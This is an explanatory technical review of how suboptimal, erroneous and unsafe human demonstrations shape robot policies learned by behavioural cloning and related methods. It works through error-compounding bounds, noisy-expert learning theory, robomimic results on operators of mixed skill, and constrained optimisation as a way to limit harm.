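# How flawed human demonstrations affect learned policies, and constrained optimisation as a remedy

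## Learning from demonstrations and the kinds of human error

Learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning, trains a machine to do a task from recordings of someone doing it. Roboticists use it widely because showing a robot arm how to hang up a tool is usually easier than programming every movement. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) explain in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that the aim is normally to match the demonstrator, not to outdo them, and a demonstrator who works badly can pass on bias and errors along with the skill.

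Human demonstrations are sometimes flawed. According to *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026), novice robot operators move more slowly than experts, make more errors and give less stable demonstrations. BridgeData V2, a dataset of more than 60,000 robot trajectories, includes suboptimal ones.

A person can demonstrate a task to a robot arm by watching the scene and steering the arm with a hand-held controller, which roboticists call teleoperation. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies one such task, Tool Hang, in which the arm slots a hook into a base and then hangs a wrench on it. It was the hardest task in the study because every stage needs precise rotation.

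### The basic terms

The standard vocabulary, set out in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022), divides a task into short time steps. At each step, the *state* describes the situation, such as the angles of the arm's joints, the position of the wrench and how far the gripper is open. The *action* is the command that the arm carries out next, such as a movement of a few millimetres towards the hook. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. In practice, the arm has only camera images and sensor readings, which may leave out part of the state.

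The *reward* is a number attached to each step that expresses the goal of the task. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, meaning one attempt from start to finish. Many methods discount it, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes:

$$\text{return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Mandlekar and colleagues used a binary reward for completing the task, so without discounting, hanging a wrench in 15 seconds would give the same return as hanging it in 30. With 20 steps per second and $\gamma = 0.999$, the returns are about 0.74 and 0.55 respectively.

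A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions from a human doing a task. It can be *suboptimal*, *erroneous* or both. It is suboptimal if the task could have been done better, for example faster or by a more direct route, and erroneous if it contains a mistake, a failure or a harmful act.

### How human input enters training

Behavioural cloning is supervised learning with the state as input and the demonstrator's action as the label. Training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible under the policy $\pi$ by maximising the sum of $\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ over all recorded steps. This objective doesn't include reward, so a fumbled grasp counts as much as a clean one. Cloning has trouble even with good data, because the policy's small errors carry the arm into states that the demonstrator never visited. On Tool Hang, with 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator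 and exact object positions as input, plain cloning succeeded in about 29% of attempts. A version with a memory of recent steps, working from camera images, reached 67%.

Interventions involve a human while the policy is running. In DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the learner acts, an expert supplies the right action for the states that the learner reached, and the policy trains on the enlarged dataset before the next round. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, used it to teach a real arm to hang a mug on a rack. A motorised replica of the arm followed the policy's commands, and the operator took control by touching its grip and gave it back by letting go. Only the steps under human control were added to the original demonstrations in the training set. The starting policy hung the mug in 6 of 25 attempts. A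 hundred further demonstrations brought that to 17, and a hundred corrected attempts over four rounds brought it to 23. Twenty-five attempts is a small sample, but a peg-insertion task gave the same ordering (7, 12 and 23). However, the policy still copies the human's corrections, including the clumsy ones.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to raise its return. Demonstrations can set the initial policy or stay in a buffer that the learner draws on alongside its own experience. Some systems, such as HIL-SERL, also use human corrections. Because training responds to reward, the learner can in principle drop a detour that the demonstrator always took. But a reward alone is not enough. Mandlekar and colleagues gave the same 200 Tool Hang demonstrations to BCQ and CQL, two reinforcement-learning algorithms for fixed datasets, and with exact object positions neither produced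 a policy that ever hung the tool. Reinforcement learning usually gets its advantage from trying out actions during training, which neither algorithm could do.

### What can be wrong with a demonstration

*Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) distinguishes incorrect demonstrations from "ambiguous" ones, which add almost nothing to what the robot has already seen, and from states that nobody demonstrated. *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations* (Sojib and Begum, 2024), which uses recordings from people with no background in robotics, sorts by outcome, separating users who struggle but finish the task from those who struggle and fail. Sorting flaws by their effect on the data is more useful for predicting what a policy will learn. These kinds of flaw overlap, and a single bad recording may contain several.

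Inefficiency is the mildest kind of error. The operator gets the wrench onto the hook, but only after pauses, a detour and a couple of corrections. The interface is often the cause. If the video lags behind the arm, the operator sees an overshoot only after it has happened, then waits and backs up. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, measured the effect in simulation. For a 2 cm target, an extra 200 milliseconds of delay raised the mean time to reach it from about 13 seconds to 26. Controllers that force the operator to switch between body parts also waste time. When the team automated the waist and moved control of the base and head to a headset, the median time to pick an item off the floor and put it on a table fell from 35.7 seconds to 16.7. *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025) also links awkward interfaces to degraded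 data, and warns that the policy may inherit the flaws.

A random slip is a mistake in an action that the same person would get right on most other tries, such as closing the gripper a centimetre short of a wrench. In the example from *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), a teacher showing a robot arm how to play air hockey misses the puck. Sojib and Begum list fatigue, distraction and unfamiliarity with the controls among the causes. Headsets may also contribute. In the Maniformer team's tests, users reported discomfort after about 19 minutes in virtual reality, compared with 62 minutes at a flat screen, although the team timed discomfort, not mistakes. Much of the research on suboptimal demonstrations has imitated slips by mixing random actions into a good policy. Sojib and Begum object that people pursuing a goal don't make mistakes that way. Someone who misses the wrench usually notices,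 so the next few seconds of the recording show an attempt to correct the mistake.

Demonstrations can be inconsistent even when none contains a mistake. Two operators may each hang the wrench perfectly, one approaching from the left of the hook and the other from the right, but a policy that averages their movements drives the wrench into the hook. One person's demonstrations also vary. Beginners explore while they demonstrate, switching grips mid-recording, and they change as they improve. The Maniformer team followed six operators whose output rose from roughly 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030 within five to seven weeks, so their early and late recordings presumably differ considerably. *TacMind* (2026) therefore advises operators to keep to one strategy per task and to act alike in similar states.

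Some demonstrations look inconsistent because the recording leaves out information the operator used. People act on what they remember from earlier in the attempt, or on things the cameras miss, so the same recorded image precedes different actions. In a Maniformer experiment, operators had to use the robot's nearer hand to pick up a block outside its view. Operators standing in the room could see the block and reached correctly, but the policy trained on their demonstrations chose the correct arm only about half the time, no better than chance. Restricting operators to the robot's own view barely helped if they already knew where the block was (53%). When operators first leaned the robot over to look, the resulting policy chose correctly in all 30 trials. Leaning over lengthens the path, so a filter that kept only the shortest demonstrations could discard the most useful ones.

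Systematic mistakes go in the same direction every time, so more demonstrations from the same source only repeat them. An operator who judges depth from a single camera may push the wrench too far past the hook on every attempt. Equipment can also cause systematic errors. If a joint's zero position is off, every recording pairs the camera image with the wrong joint angle. Maniformer injected offsets of this kind into demonstrations of a test-tube handover. When all 100 demonstrations had offsets in the same direction, the policy completed the precise part of the task in 27% of trials. When 25 of the 100 were clean, it succeeded in 67%, about the same as with 100 clean ones. Offsets that averaged to zero across the dataset did no better than the one-sided ones (20%), so it is unsafe to assume that errors are harmless because they average to zero.

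Teachers' false beliefs about the learner also cause systematic gaps in the demonstrations. Sena and Howard describe teachers who overestimate what the robot has learned and stop too early, leaving whole regions of the task undemonstrated. In the wrench example, the operator might never demonstrate starting from the far side of the table.

Some demonstrations fail outright. In a spoon-picking task, Sojib and Begum describe a user who knocked the spoon's holder out of place and never got the spoon into the cup. Such failures usually come from poor control of the robot, but Sena and Howard note that a teacher may also forget halfway through which object they meant to pick. Deleting failed demonstrations also discards usable segments, as Sojib, Ghattas and Begum point out in *Curating Non-Expert Demonstrations for Safer Imitation Learning*. Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Donut as I do*, instead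 treat failures as examples of what not to do.

Even failures may be worth keeping in the ordinary training set. The demonstrators in *From virtual demonstration to real-world manipulation using LSTM and MDN* (2016) bumped the arm into shelves, dropped objects and pushed them too far, and some never finished. Every recording was used for training, and the robot learned to correct its own mistakes both in simulation and on real hardware. The demonstrators had always tried to repair their errors, so the data also contained recoveries, which probably explain the result.

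A successful demonstration can include an unsafe act, as when an operator hangs a wrench in good time but dents the frame on the way. Sojib and Begum describe a novice who slams the refrigerator door while showing a robot how to fetch the milk, and in their spoon task a user displaced the holder but still delivered the spoon. One cause is a stiff controller, which drives the arm towards its commanded position even when something blocks it. When an experienced operator opened a door with a stiff controller, the Maniformer team measured a peak contact force of 120.5 newtons on a representative run, against 34.6 newtons with a controller that yields to contact. The operator still opened the door in 25 of 30 trials with the stiff controller, and a label that records only success or failure would mark all 25 as successful, regardless of contact force.

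Some demonstrations show motions that the robot cannot reproduce. This hardly arises with remote control, where the robot made every recorded movement. Newer interfaces record the person's hand without a robot, so they can capture motions too fast for the arm's motors, such as flicking a wrench onto a hook. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimal version of the problem, in which a simulated point had to travel eight metres under a speed limit and half of the 20 demonstrations broke the limit. A standard imitation method reached the goal in 15% of trials. The success rate rose to 90% when training gave less weight to demonstrated movements unlike any the learner had experienced.

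### Doing badly and doing harm

A harmful demonstration can have a higher return than a harmless one. Suppose one operator takes 30 seconds to hang the wrench and touches nothing else, while another takes 15 seconds and dents the frame. Under the discounted reward above, the careful demonstration has a return of 0.55 and the damaging one 0.74, so a method that ranks demonstrations by return places the damaging one higher. An operator who gives up and sets the wrench down gently gets a return of zero, even though this causes no harm.

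Inefficiency mostly wastes time, while an unsafe act may not reduce the return. Slips and failures, such as dropping a wrench, may only waste time or may be unsafe, depending on what the wrench hits. Inconsistent or infeasible demonstrations may be harmless when the human performs them and become dangerous only when the policy imitates them.

A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each dent. The designer would then have to decide in advance how many seconds of saved time offset one dent, and a policy that saves more time than that per dent will still dent the frame.

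Constrained optimisation instead measures harm with a separate cost, which is zero on almost every step and positive only when something like a collision happens. Training then looks for the highest return among policies whose expected total cost stays within a fixed limit, so the arm can keep the operator's quick route to the hook only if it stops hitting the frame on the way.

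## How errors in demonstrations reach the policy

Behavioural cloning teaches the policy how often people did each thing in each state. Take one state $s$ that occurs in many recordings, say with the wrench a centimetre from the hook, and let $p(a \mid s)$ be the share of those recordings in which the operator took action $a$. Averaged over the recordings, the cloning objective for that state is

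$$\sum_a p(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s) = \sum_a p(a \mid s)\log p(a \mid s) - \sum_a p(a \mid s)\log\frac{p(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

The first sum on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is a divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero only when $\pi(a \mid s)$ equals $p(a \mid s)$ for every action. With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, training therefore reproduces the frequencies in the data. If one operator in ten jerks the wrench sideways at this point, the cloned policy does so on one in ten visits to this state.

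Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) use the same fact to analyse cloning in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. They also point out that a learner has no information about the demonstrator's behaviour in states that no recording contains, so the learner's actions there are arbitrary.

### Cloning a mixture of good and bad demonstrators

Suppose a share $q$ of the demonstrations comes from a bad policy $\pi_B$ and the rest from a good policy $\pi_G$. An exact clone of the mixture starts in the same states as the demonstrators. It takes each action as often as they did, so it arrives at the second step with the same distribution of states, and the argument repeats for every later step. The clone therefore earns the same average reward at each step as the pool of demonstrators. Writing $J$ for expected return,

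$$J(\pi_{\text{clone}}) = (1-q)\,J(\pi_G) + q\,J(\pi_B) = J(\pi_G) - q\,[J(\pi_G) - J(\pi_B)]$$

If good operators hang the wrench in 90% of attempts and bad operators in 30%, and 10% of the demonstrations come from bad operators, a policy cloned from the demonstrations succeeds in 84% of attempts. More recordings from the same pool would not raise that rate. Part of this shortfall can persist through reinforcement learning if the objective includes a term that rewards agreement with the demonstrations.

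The argument assumes that the state contains everything that affects what happens next and that the policy receives the current time step as input. Neither assumption quite holds for a robot with two cameras, but the result is a good guide to the target of cloning.

Expected harm follows the same formula, although the clone may distribute the harm differently. Suppose bad operators dent the frame at two separate moments, good operators never do, and both groups pass through the same states. One demonstration in ten then contains dents. The clone chooses its action independently at each of the two moments, with a 10% chance of a dent each time, so 19% of its attempts contain at least one. The demonstrations and the clone's attempts both average 0.2 dents.

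Clones of simulated demonstrators mostly do about as well as the formula predicts, or worse. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, partially trained reinforcement-learning agents on two simulated locomotion tasks and seven Atari games, then cloned them from one demonstration for locomotion or ten for Atari. The clone scored below the demonstrator's average on six of the nine tasks, for example 29.75 points against 34.5 on Breakout. It scored about the same on Seaquest (530 against 524) and higher on Q\*bert (1,014 against 770). The clones' scores come from the best of three training runs, so a typical clone probably did somewhat worse.

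The overall share of bad demonstrations can also be misleading, because good and bad operators don't visit the same states. Suppose 100 of 1,000 demonstrations are bad, and the wrench twists in the gripper in half of the bad ones but in only 1% of the good ones. The dataset then contains 50 bad examples of what to do with a twisted wrench and 9 good ones:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.050}{0.059} \approx 85\%$$

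So the clone learns to handle a twisted wrench mostly from the operators who do it worst. An exact clone would twist the wrench in only 5.9% of attempts, which is why its average performance would still match the operators'. A real clone also makes errors of its own. If these twist the wrench in 20% of attempts, the clone will go on to imitate the bad operators in about 17% of all attempts, compared with 5% for an exact clone.

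### The demonstrator's shortfall and the learner's

Let $\pi^*$ be the best possible policy, $\pi_E$ the demonstrator's policy (or the pool's) and $\hat\pi$ the learned one. The total shortfall then has two parts:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_E)]}_{\text{demonstrator's own shortfall}} + \underbrace{[J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi)]}_{\text{imitation error}}$$

Bad demonstrations in the mixture add to the demonstrator's part of the loss. Most imitation theory covers only the other part, the learner's loss relative to the demonstrator. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measure this loss and stress that the demonstrator may follow any policy, good or bad. Such a guarantee can therefore hold even if the robot dents the frame as often as the demonstrator did.

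The demonstrator's own shortfall and the learner's imitation error aren't independent, because poor demonstrators can also be harder to imitate. In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, Syed and Schapire consider a learner that disagrees with the demonstrator's action with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each time step, measured in the states the demonstrator visits. For a task of $T$ steps with reward at most $R_{\max}$ per step, they prove that the imitation error is at most $2\sqrt{\epsilon}\,T^2R_{\max}$ for any demonstrator, and also at most $4\epsilon T^3R_{\max} + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the demonstrator's shortfall. When $\Delta$ is small, halving $\epsilon$ roughly halves the bound. Without that assumption, $\epsilon$ has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound.

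They explain the difference with the example of a perfect demonstrator who chooses at random between two equally good actions in every state. No deterministic policy can predict the choice more than half the time, so $\epsilon$ is at least 0.5, yet a learner that picks either action is also perfect. If the actions weren't equally good, the same disagreement could cause a large loss. The bounds' numerical values are of little practical use, because both are below the largest possible loss only when $\epsilon$ is under $1/(4T^2)$, or one error in 40,000 for a task of 100 steps.

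### How small errors compound

Consider a slip that nobody can recover from, such as dropping the wrench off the table, with a 1% chance at each step. The chance of getting through 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Suppose a policy acts 20 times per second, and each step has an independent 1% chance of a slip that ruins the task. The chance of success is about 37% after five seconds, or 100 steps, and about 5% after 15 seconds. These figures are the same whether the policy copied the slip from an operator or learned imperfectly.

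Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors of the second sort can cost an amount that grows with the square of the task's length. Rajaraman and colleagues give a short informal derivation. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the learner departs from the demonstrator's action at a given step, provided it hasn't departed before. The first departure comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, which is at most $\epsilon$. In the worst case the learner is then lost and earns nothing for the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

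$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le \epsilon T^2$$

The bound grows with $T^2$ because a longer task gives the policy more chances to make a mistake and more time to lose reward after one. With an error rate of 0.1% over 300 steps, the bound allows a loss of up to 90 steps' worth of reward.

Growth of this kind does occur in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. During training it sees the correct previous item, but afterwards it sees only its own prediction. With a 1% error rate in training, the paper's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in a sequence of 100, compared with one if mistakes did not affect later predictions.

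In these bounds, $\epsilon$ measures the policy's disagreement with the demonstrator, so copying a harmful action counts as correct. Flawed demonstrations can still raise $\epsilon$ when operators act differently in the same state, because their actions are then hard to predict. Each misprediction can take the arm into an unfamiliar state.

### When interactive correction helps

Ross and colleagues addressed this problem with DAgger, a method in which an expert labels the states that the learner reaches. Their analysis depends on $u$, the most that one mistake can worsen performance if the demonstrator then takes over.

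Start with an episode that the demonstrator controls throughout. Give the learner control of the first step, then of the first two, and so on until it controls all $T$. Each change hands over one more step. It costs nothing if the learner agrees with the demonstrator there, and at most $u$ if it doesn't. Over the whole episode,

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le u\,T\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the rate of disagreement in states that the learner itself reaches. Cloning never measures this rate, whereas DAgger trains the policy to reduce it.

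If the wrench is slightly out of line, a competent operator straightens it within a few steps. With $u = 5$, an error rate of 0.1% over 300 steps reduces the total reward by at most 1.5 steps' worth, compared with 90 under the quadratic bound. But if a mistake sends the wrench to the floor, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is then no better than the quadratic one.

The bound still compares the learner with the demonstrator who corrects it, so corrections don't remove the demonstrator's shortfall. A demonstrator who recovers badly from errors also makes $u$ larger.

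Robertson and Walter (2020), in *Concurrent Training Improves the Performance of Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, suggest a way to judge whether mistakes are recoverable. They define an imperfect expert that takes a random action with a small fixed probability, and infer that $u$ is small if this noise hardly changes the total return. This check is reasonable for ordinary slips, but $u$ depends on the worst mistake available, and random actions may almost never include the one that drops the wrench.

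### Later results on the length of the task

The quadratic bound describes a worst case, and later work has found both better and worse behaviour. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that in a task with $S$ states and $N$ demonstrations, cloning a deterministic demonstrator loses at most on the order of $ST^2/N$. They also proved that no method can guarantee a better rate, even if it can query the demonstrator while acting, because some states never come up during training and a wrong guess there can ruin the rest of the attempt. This is consistent with the benefit of DAgger, which depends on mistakes being recoverable. An accurate simulator lowers the bound to the order of $ST^{3/2}/N$ by letting the learner work out where its actions lead.

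Foster and colleagues obtained a more favourable result for the logarithmic objective that cloning normally uses. Suppose the demonstrator is deterministic and the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's. With $n$ demonstrations, the loss is at most on the order of

$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward in an episode. The number of steps doesn't appear. If the only reward is a single point for hanging the wrench, a longer task needs no more demonstrations than a short one, provided the set of candidates is no larger. If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows in proportion to the length. The quadratic growth returns when the policy has a separate rule for each time step, because the number of candidate policies then multiplies with every step. In their tests on a simulated walking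 robot and an Atari game, the loss, measured relative to the total reward available, didn't grow with the length of the task.

Human demonstrations probably break some of these conditions. A pool of operators with different habits behaves like a single demonstrator who acts at random. Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable for random demonstrators when every step earns reward. An operator who uses information the cameras miss may also follow a policy that isn't among the candidates.

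Imitation is harder for robots because their actions are continuous. A policy can copy its teacher's chess move exactly, but it can't be expected to reproduce a movement of 3.217 millimetres exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic and the physical system damps out disturbances.

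The proof considers two possible worlds, each with its own physics and demonstrator. Each demonstrator keeps the system steady in their own world but would destabilise the other, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell the worlds apart. A smooth policy that imitates the recordings well must therefore destabilise one of the two. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but would imitate the demonstrator poorly. The result covers every method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a smooth policy with simple randomness.

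Changing the policy or the data can avoid this problem. Simchowitz and colleagues tested cloning with a squared-error objective on a deliberately difficult system, and its errors grew quickly. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually refining random noise, did better. Results improved further with action chunking, in which the policy executed four or eight predicted actions before observing the state again. Plain cloning also works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states.

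In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that action chunking prevents errors from growing exponentially in systems that settle down by themselves. They argue that many robot arms come close to this because a low-level controller pulls the arm towards each commanded position. For systems that don't, they add random disturbances while the expert demonstrates, so that the data include responses to small deviations. These disturbances can improve the policy, but an operator's mistake is different because the bad action itself becomes a training label.

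### Why averaging two good actions can give a bad one

Many robot policies output a single action and learn by minimising the squared difference between it and the recorded action $a$. In a given state, the output $m$ that minimises the average of $(a-m)^2$ is the mean of the recorded actions.

Suppose half the operators pass 4 cm to the left of the hook and half pass 4 cm to the right. A policy that goes left has zero error on half the recordings and an error of 8 cm on the others, for an average squared error of 32 cm². A policy that drives straight into the hook has an error of 4 cm on every recording, for an average squared error of 16 cm². Minimising squared error therefore leads to the collision, even though nobody demonstrated it. More demonstrations only make the estimate of the mean more precise. This objective is suitable when any action between two good actions is also good, which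 is often true of speed but often false when there is an obstacle in the way.

A policy that can represent several separate peaks of probability avoids this. According to Simchowitz and colleagues, people usually choose diffusion policies for this ability, although their results suggest that such policies can also help with a single consistent demonstrator. Chunking may also help, because a policy that commits to several steps at a time has fewer chances to switch from the left route to the right one halfway.

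However, a policy that keeps the peaks separate also reproduces the bad ones. Suppose 10% of operators push the wrench 10 mm too far past the hook and the rest stop in the right place. A policy that averages the demonstrations pushes it 1 mm too far every time, while one that reproduces the full distribution pushes it 10 mm too far in 10% of attempts. If the tolerance is 2 mm, the averaging policy always succeeds and the other fails 10% of the time. If the tolerance is 0.5 mm, the averaging policy always fails and the other still succeeds 90% of the time.

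### Random and systematic errors

A cloned policy can outperform its demonstrators if their mistakes cancel out. Brown and colleagues expect at most a slight improvement, and only when the mistakes are spread roughly uniformly at random. With discrete actions, mistakes cancel out only if they are random, the correct action is the most common one in each state, and the policy chooses that action instead of copying how often the demonstrators took each one.

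If slips are unrecoverable, a policy that copies a 1% slip rate finishes 100 steps in 37% of attempts. A policy that always takes the most common action would never slip, because 99% of the recorded actions in each state are correct. Both policies learn from the same demonstrations and differ only in how they choose an action.

A majority vote also needs enough recordings of each state. If each operator has an independent 10% chance of a mistake, the majority of five recordings is wrong less than 1% of the time. But when an error is systematic and most operators make it, collecting more data makes the policy more likely to be wrong. If 60% of operators share the same bad habit, the majority is wrong about 68% of the time with five recordings and about 98% of the time with 101.

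The correct action has to be in the majority in every state that matters, not just in the dataset as a whole. In the twisted wrench example, 90% of the demonstrations were good, but 85% of those that reached the difficult state were bad. If the bad operators all did the same thing there, taking the most common action would raise the chance of copying them from 85% to 100%.

Errors in continuous actions can cancel out when averaged if they aren't biased in any direction or correlated with one another. The Maniformer team's joint offsets averaged to zero but still harmed the policy because they were correlated.

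Persistent errors can teach the policy a false rule. Suppose an operator's hand drifts left for a full second. The recording then shows the operator moving the arm left when it is already left of its path, and the policy may learn to move further left when it is too far left. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, credit Swamy and colleagues with analysing this problem, though correcting it required strong assumptions. Tests with human data are needed to show how often real mistakes are random enough to cancel out.

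### Learning from a noisy expert

Sriraman and colleagues asked how much data a learner needs if it wants to match the demonstrator's intended behaviour and ignore the slips. Adam Block, who worked with Foster on the more favourable result for cloning, is also an author of this one. At every step, the expert follows a clean policy $\pi^*$ with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise takes an action from a noise distribution $\nu$:

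$$\pi^*_\eta(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy without slips, which need not be the best possible policy. The goal is to train a learner that matches the return of $\pi^*$, using only demonstrations from the noisy version.

Ordinary cloning would converge on the noisy expert, including the slips. The paper therefore studies a stronger form of cloning that is given both $\eta$ and $\nu$ and looks for the clean policy whose noisy version best fits the recordings. Even this can require a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the length of the task, by a factor of about $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$. The paper constructs tasks with only three actions in which this growth occurs, and proves that no method that learns only from recordings can avoid it in general.

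An intuitive explanation is that a recording stops being informative after the first irreversible slip. The chance that a recording of $T$ steps contains no slip is $(1-\eta)^T$, so clean examples of the later stages become extremely rare.

In *on-policy distillation*, the learner acts and the expert gives its own action, or its action probabilities, for each state that the learner reaches. The expert's answers are just as noisy as before, but a slip in an answer no longer changes what happens next. The factor for the comparison between noisy and clean behaviour falls to about $1/(1-\eta)^2$, whatever the length of the task. For 100 steps, the formulas give the following values, up to constants:

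| Chance of a slip per step | Recordings with no slip | Factor for cloning | Factor for on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 2.8 | 1.02 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 190 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 0.003% | 46,000 | 1.23 |

Cloning is therefore still reasonable when slips are rare compared with the length of the task. Trouble begins when a typical recording contains several.

These factors hold if the noise isn't much more likely than the compared policies to choose the actions those policies use. Deterministic policies always satisfy this condition. Without it, the penalty for on-policy distillation grows only polynomially with the length of the task. The factors also don't give the total number of interactions needed, because the paper's general algorithm, NAIL, needs a number of rounds that grows with the square of the task's length.

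All the results here assume that the clean policy is among a finite set of candidates, and those so far also assume that the learner knows the noise. If the noise is unknown, it may be impossible to tell the expert's intention from the mistakes. Learning the clean policy is still possible if the clean expert is deterministic, the slip rate is at most $\alpha$, the noise gives no single action a probability above $\rho$, and $\alpha(1+\rho) < 1$.

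This condition means that the correct action must be the most common one. It appears with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and a given wrong action with probability at most $\alpha\rho$. If every mistake is the same wrong action, $\rho$ is 1 and the expert must be wrong less than half the time. If mistakes are spread evenly over 100 actions, the expert can be wrong almost 99% of the time, although learning becomes very slow near that limit.

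The experiments used small language models. In one, the model had to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write out the intermediate steps. The expert had a 20% chance of an error at each token and produced only noise after its first error. Cloning learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the expert, while two versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. With a clean expert, cloning learned fastest. The noise in this test was especially harmful to cloning because everything after the first error was useless.

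Standard on-policy distillation also failed in the noisy addition task, so asking the expert about states the learner reached wasn't enough. In the standard versions, the learner sampled from its probabilities while generating an attempt, which can add errors and lead to states where the expert's answer is useless. In the NAIL versions, it always took its most probable action. On a set of school mathematics problems with a very noisy teacher, only one of the two NAIL versions learned anything.

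A human operator could not easily take the teacher's place in these experiments. On-policy distillation needs an answer for every state in an attempt, and a person controlling a robot arm at 20 steps per second can't provide a million of them. People's mistakes also tend to follow more of a pattern than this model allows. The theorem doesn't cover errors that affect a whole demonstration, or errors concentrated at decisive moments, such as when the wrench is about to touch the hook. The paper leaves both for future work.

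With a pool of operators, the effect of querying would depend on who answers. In the example of the twisted wrench, 85% of the recorded responses came from bad operators because good operators rarely got into that state. If the robot stopped there and asked an operator chosen at random from the whole pool, bad operators would give only 10% of the answers. They would give all of the answers if the robot asked the same bad operator every time.

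## Experiments with imperfect human demonstrators

Under the mixture formula, a cloned policy should do about as well as its demonstrators do on average. In experiments with real operators, clones often do worse than this, partly because people who do a task badly are also harder to copy. A few experiments find that poor demonstrations help.

### Operators of different skill

The robomimic datasets, from a 2021 study by Mandlekar and colleagues, are still a standard benchmark for learning from demonstrations of mixed quality. For each of four simulated tasks, the team collected 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator and 300 from a group of six. Two of the six were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each gave 50 demonstrations.

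In the Square task, the arm has to place a square nut on a rod. With exact object positions as input, plain cloning succeeded in 78.7% of attempts when it learned from the experienced operator and 52.7% when it learned from the group, even though the group supplied 100 more demonstrations. Cloning with a memory of recent steps fell only from 84.0% to 78.0%. In Can, where the arm moves a drinks can from one bin to another, the version with memory reached 100% on both datasets. The largest drop for the version with memory was from 72.0% to 42.0%, in Transport, where one arm hands a hammer to another, with camera images as input.

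According to Sojib and Begum, every demonstration from the mixed group eventually succeeded. A policy that copied the group exactly would therefore succeed too, so the drop on Square comes from errors in imitation. The operators' pauses, missed grasps and differing styles presumably made their actions harder to predict. When Mandlekar and colleagues switched to a policy that outputs a single action, success on Transport with the mixed group's demonstrations fell by a relative 58%.

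The team also trained policies on each skill level separately and on pairs of levels, with these success rates:

| Training demonstrations | Can, plain cloning | Can, with memory | Square, plain cloning | Square, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 inexperienced | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 adequate | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| 100 experienced | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
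| 100 experienced + 100 inexperienced | 76.0% | 100% | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| 100 experienced + 100 adequate | 90.7% | 100% | 56.7% | 74.0% |

Adding the inexperienced operators' demonstrations to the experienced operators' made plain cloning worse on both tasks but helped the version with memory. On Square, the inexperienced operators' demonstrations raised that version's success rate almost as much as the adequate operators' did. Sojib and Begum think this is because inefficient operators wander into more states, so the policy gets examples of what to do there. Good demonstrations still helped more. The same method reached 84.0% with 200 demonstrations from the single experienced operator, although some of that advantage may come from learning one person's style.

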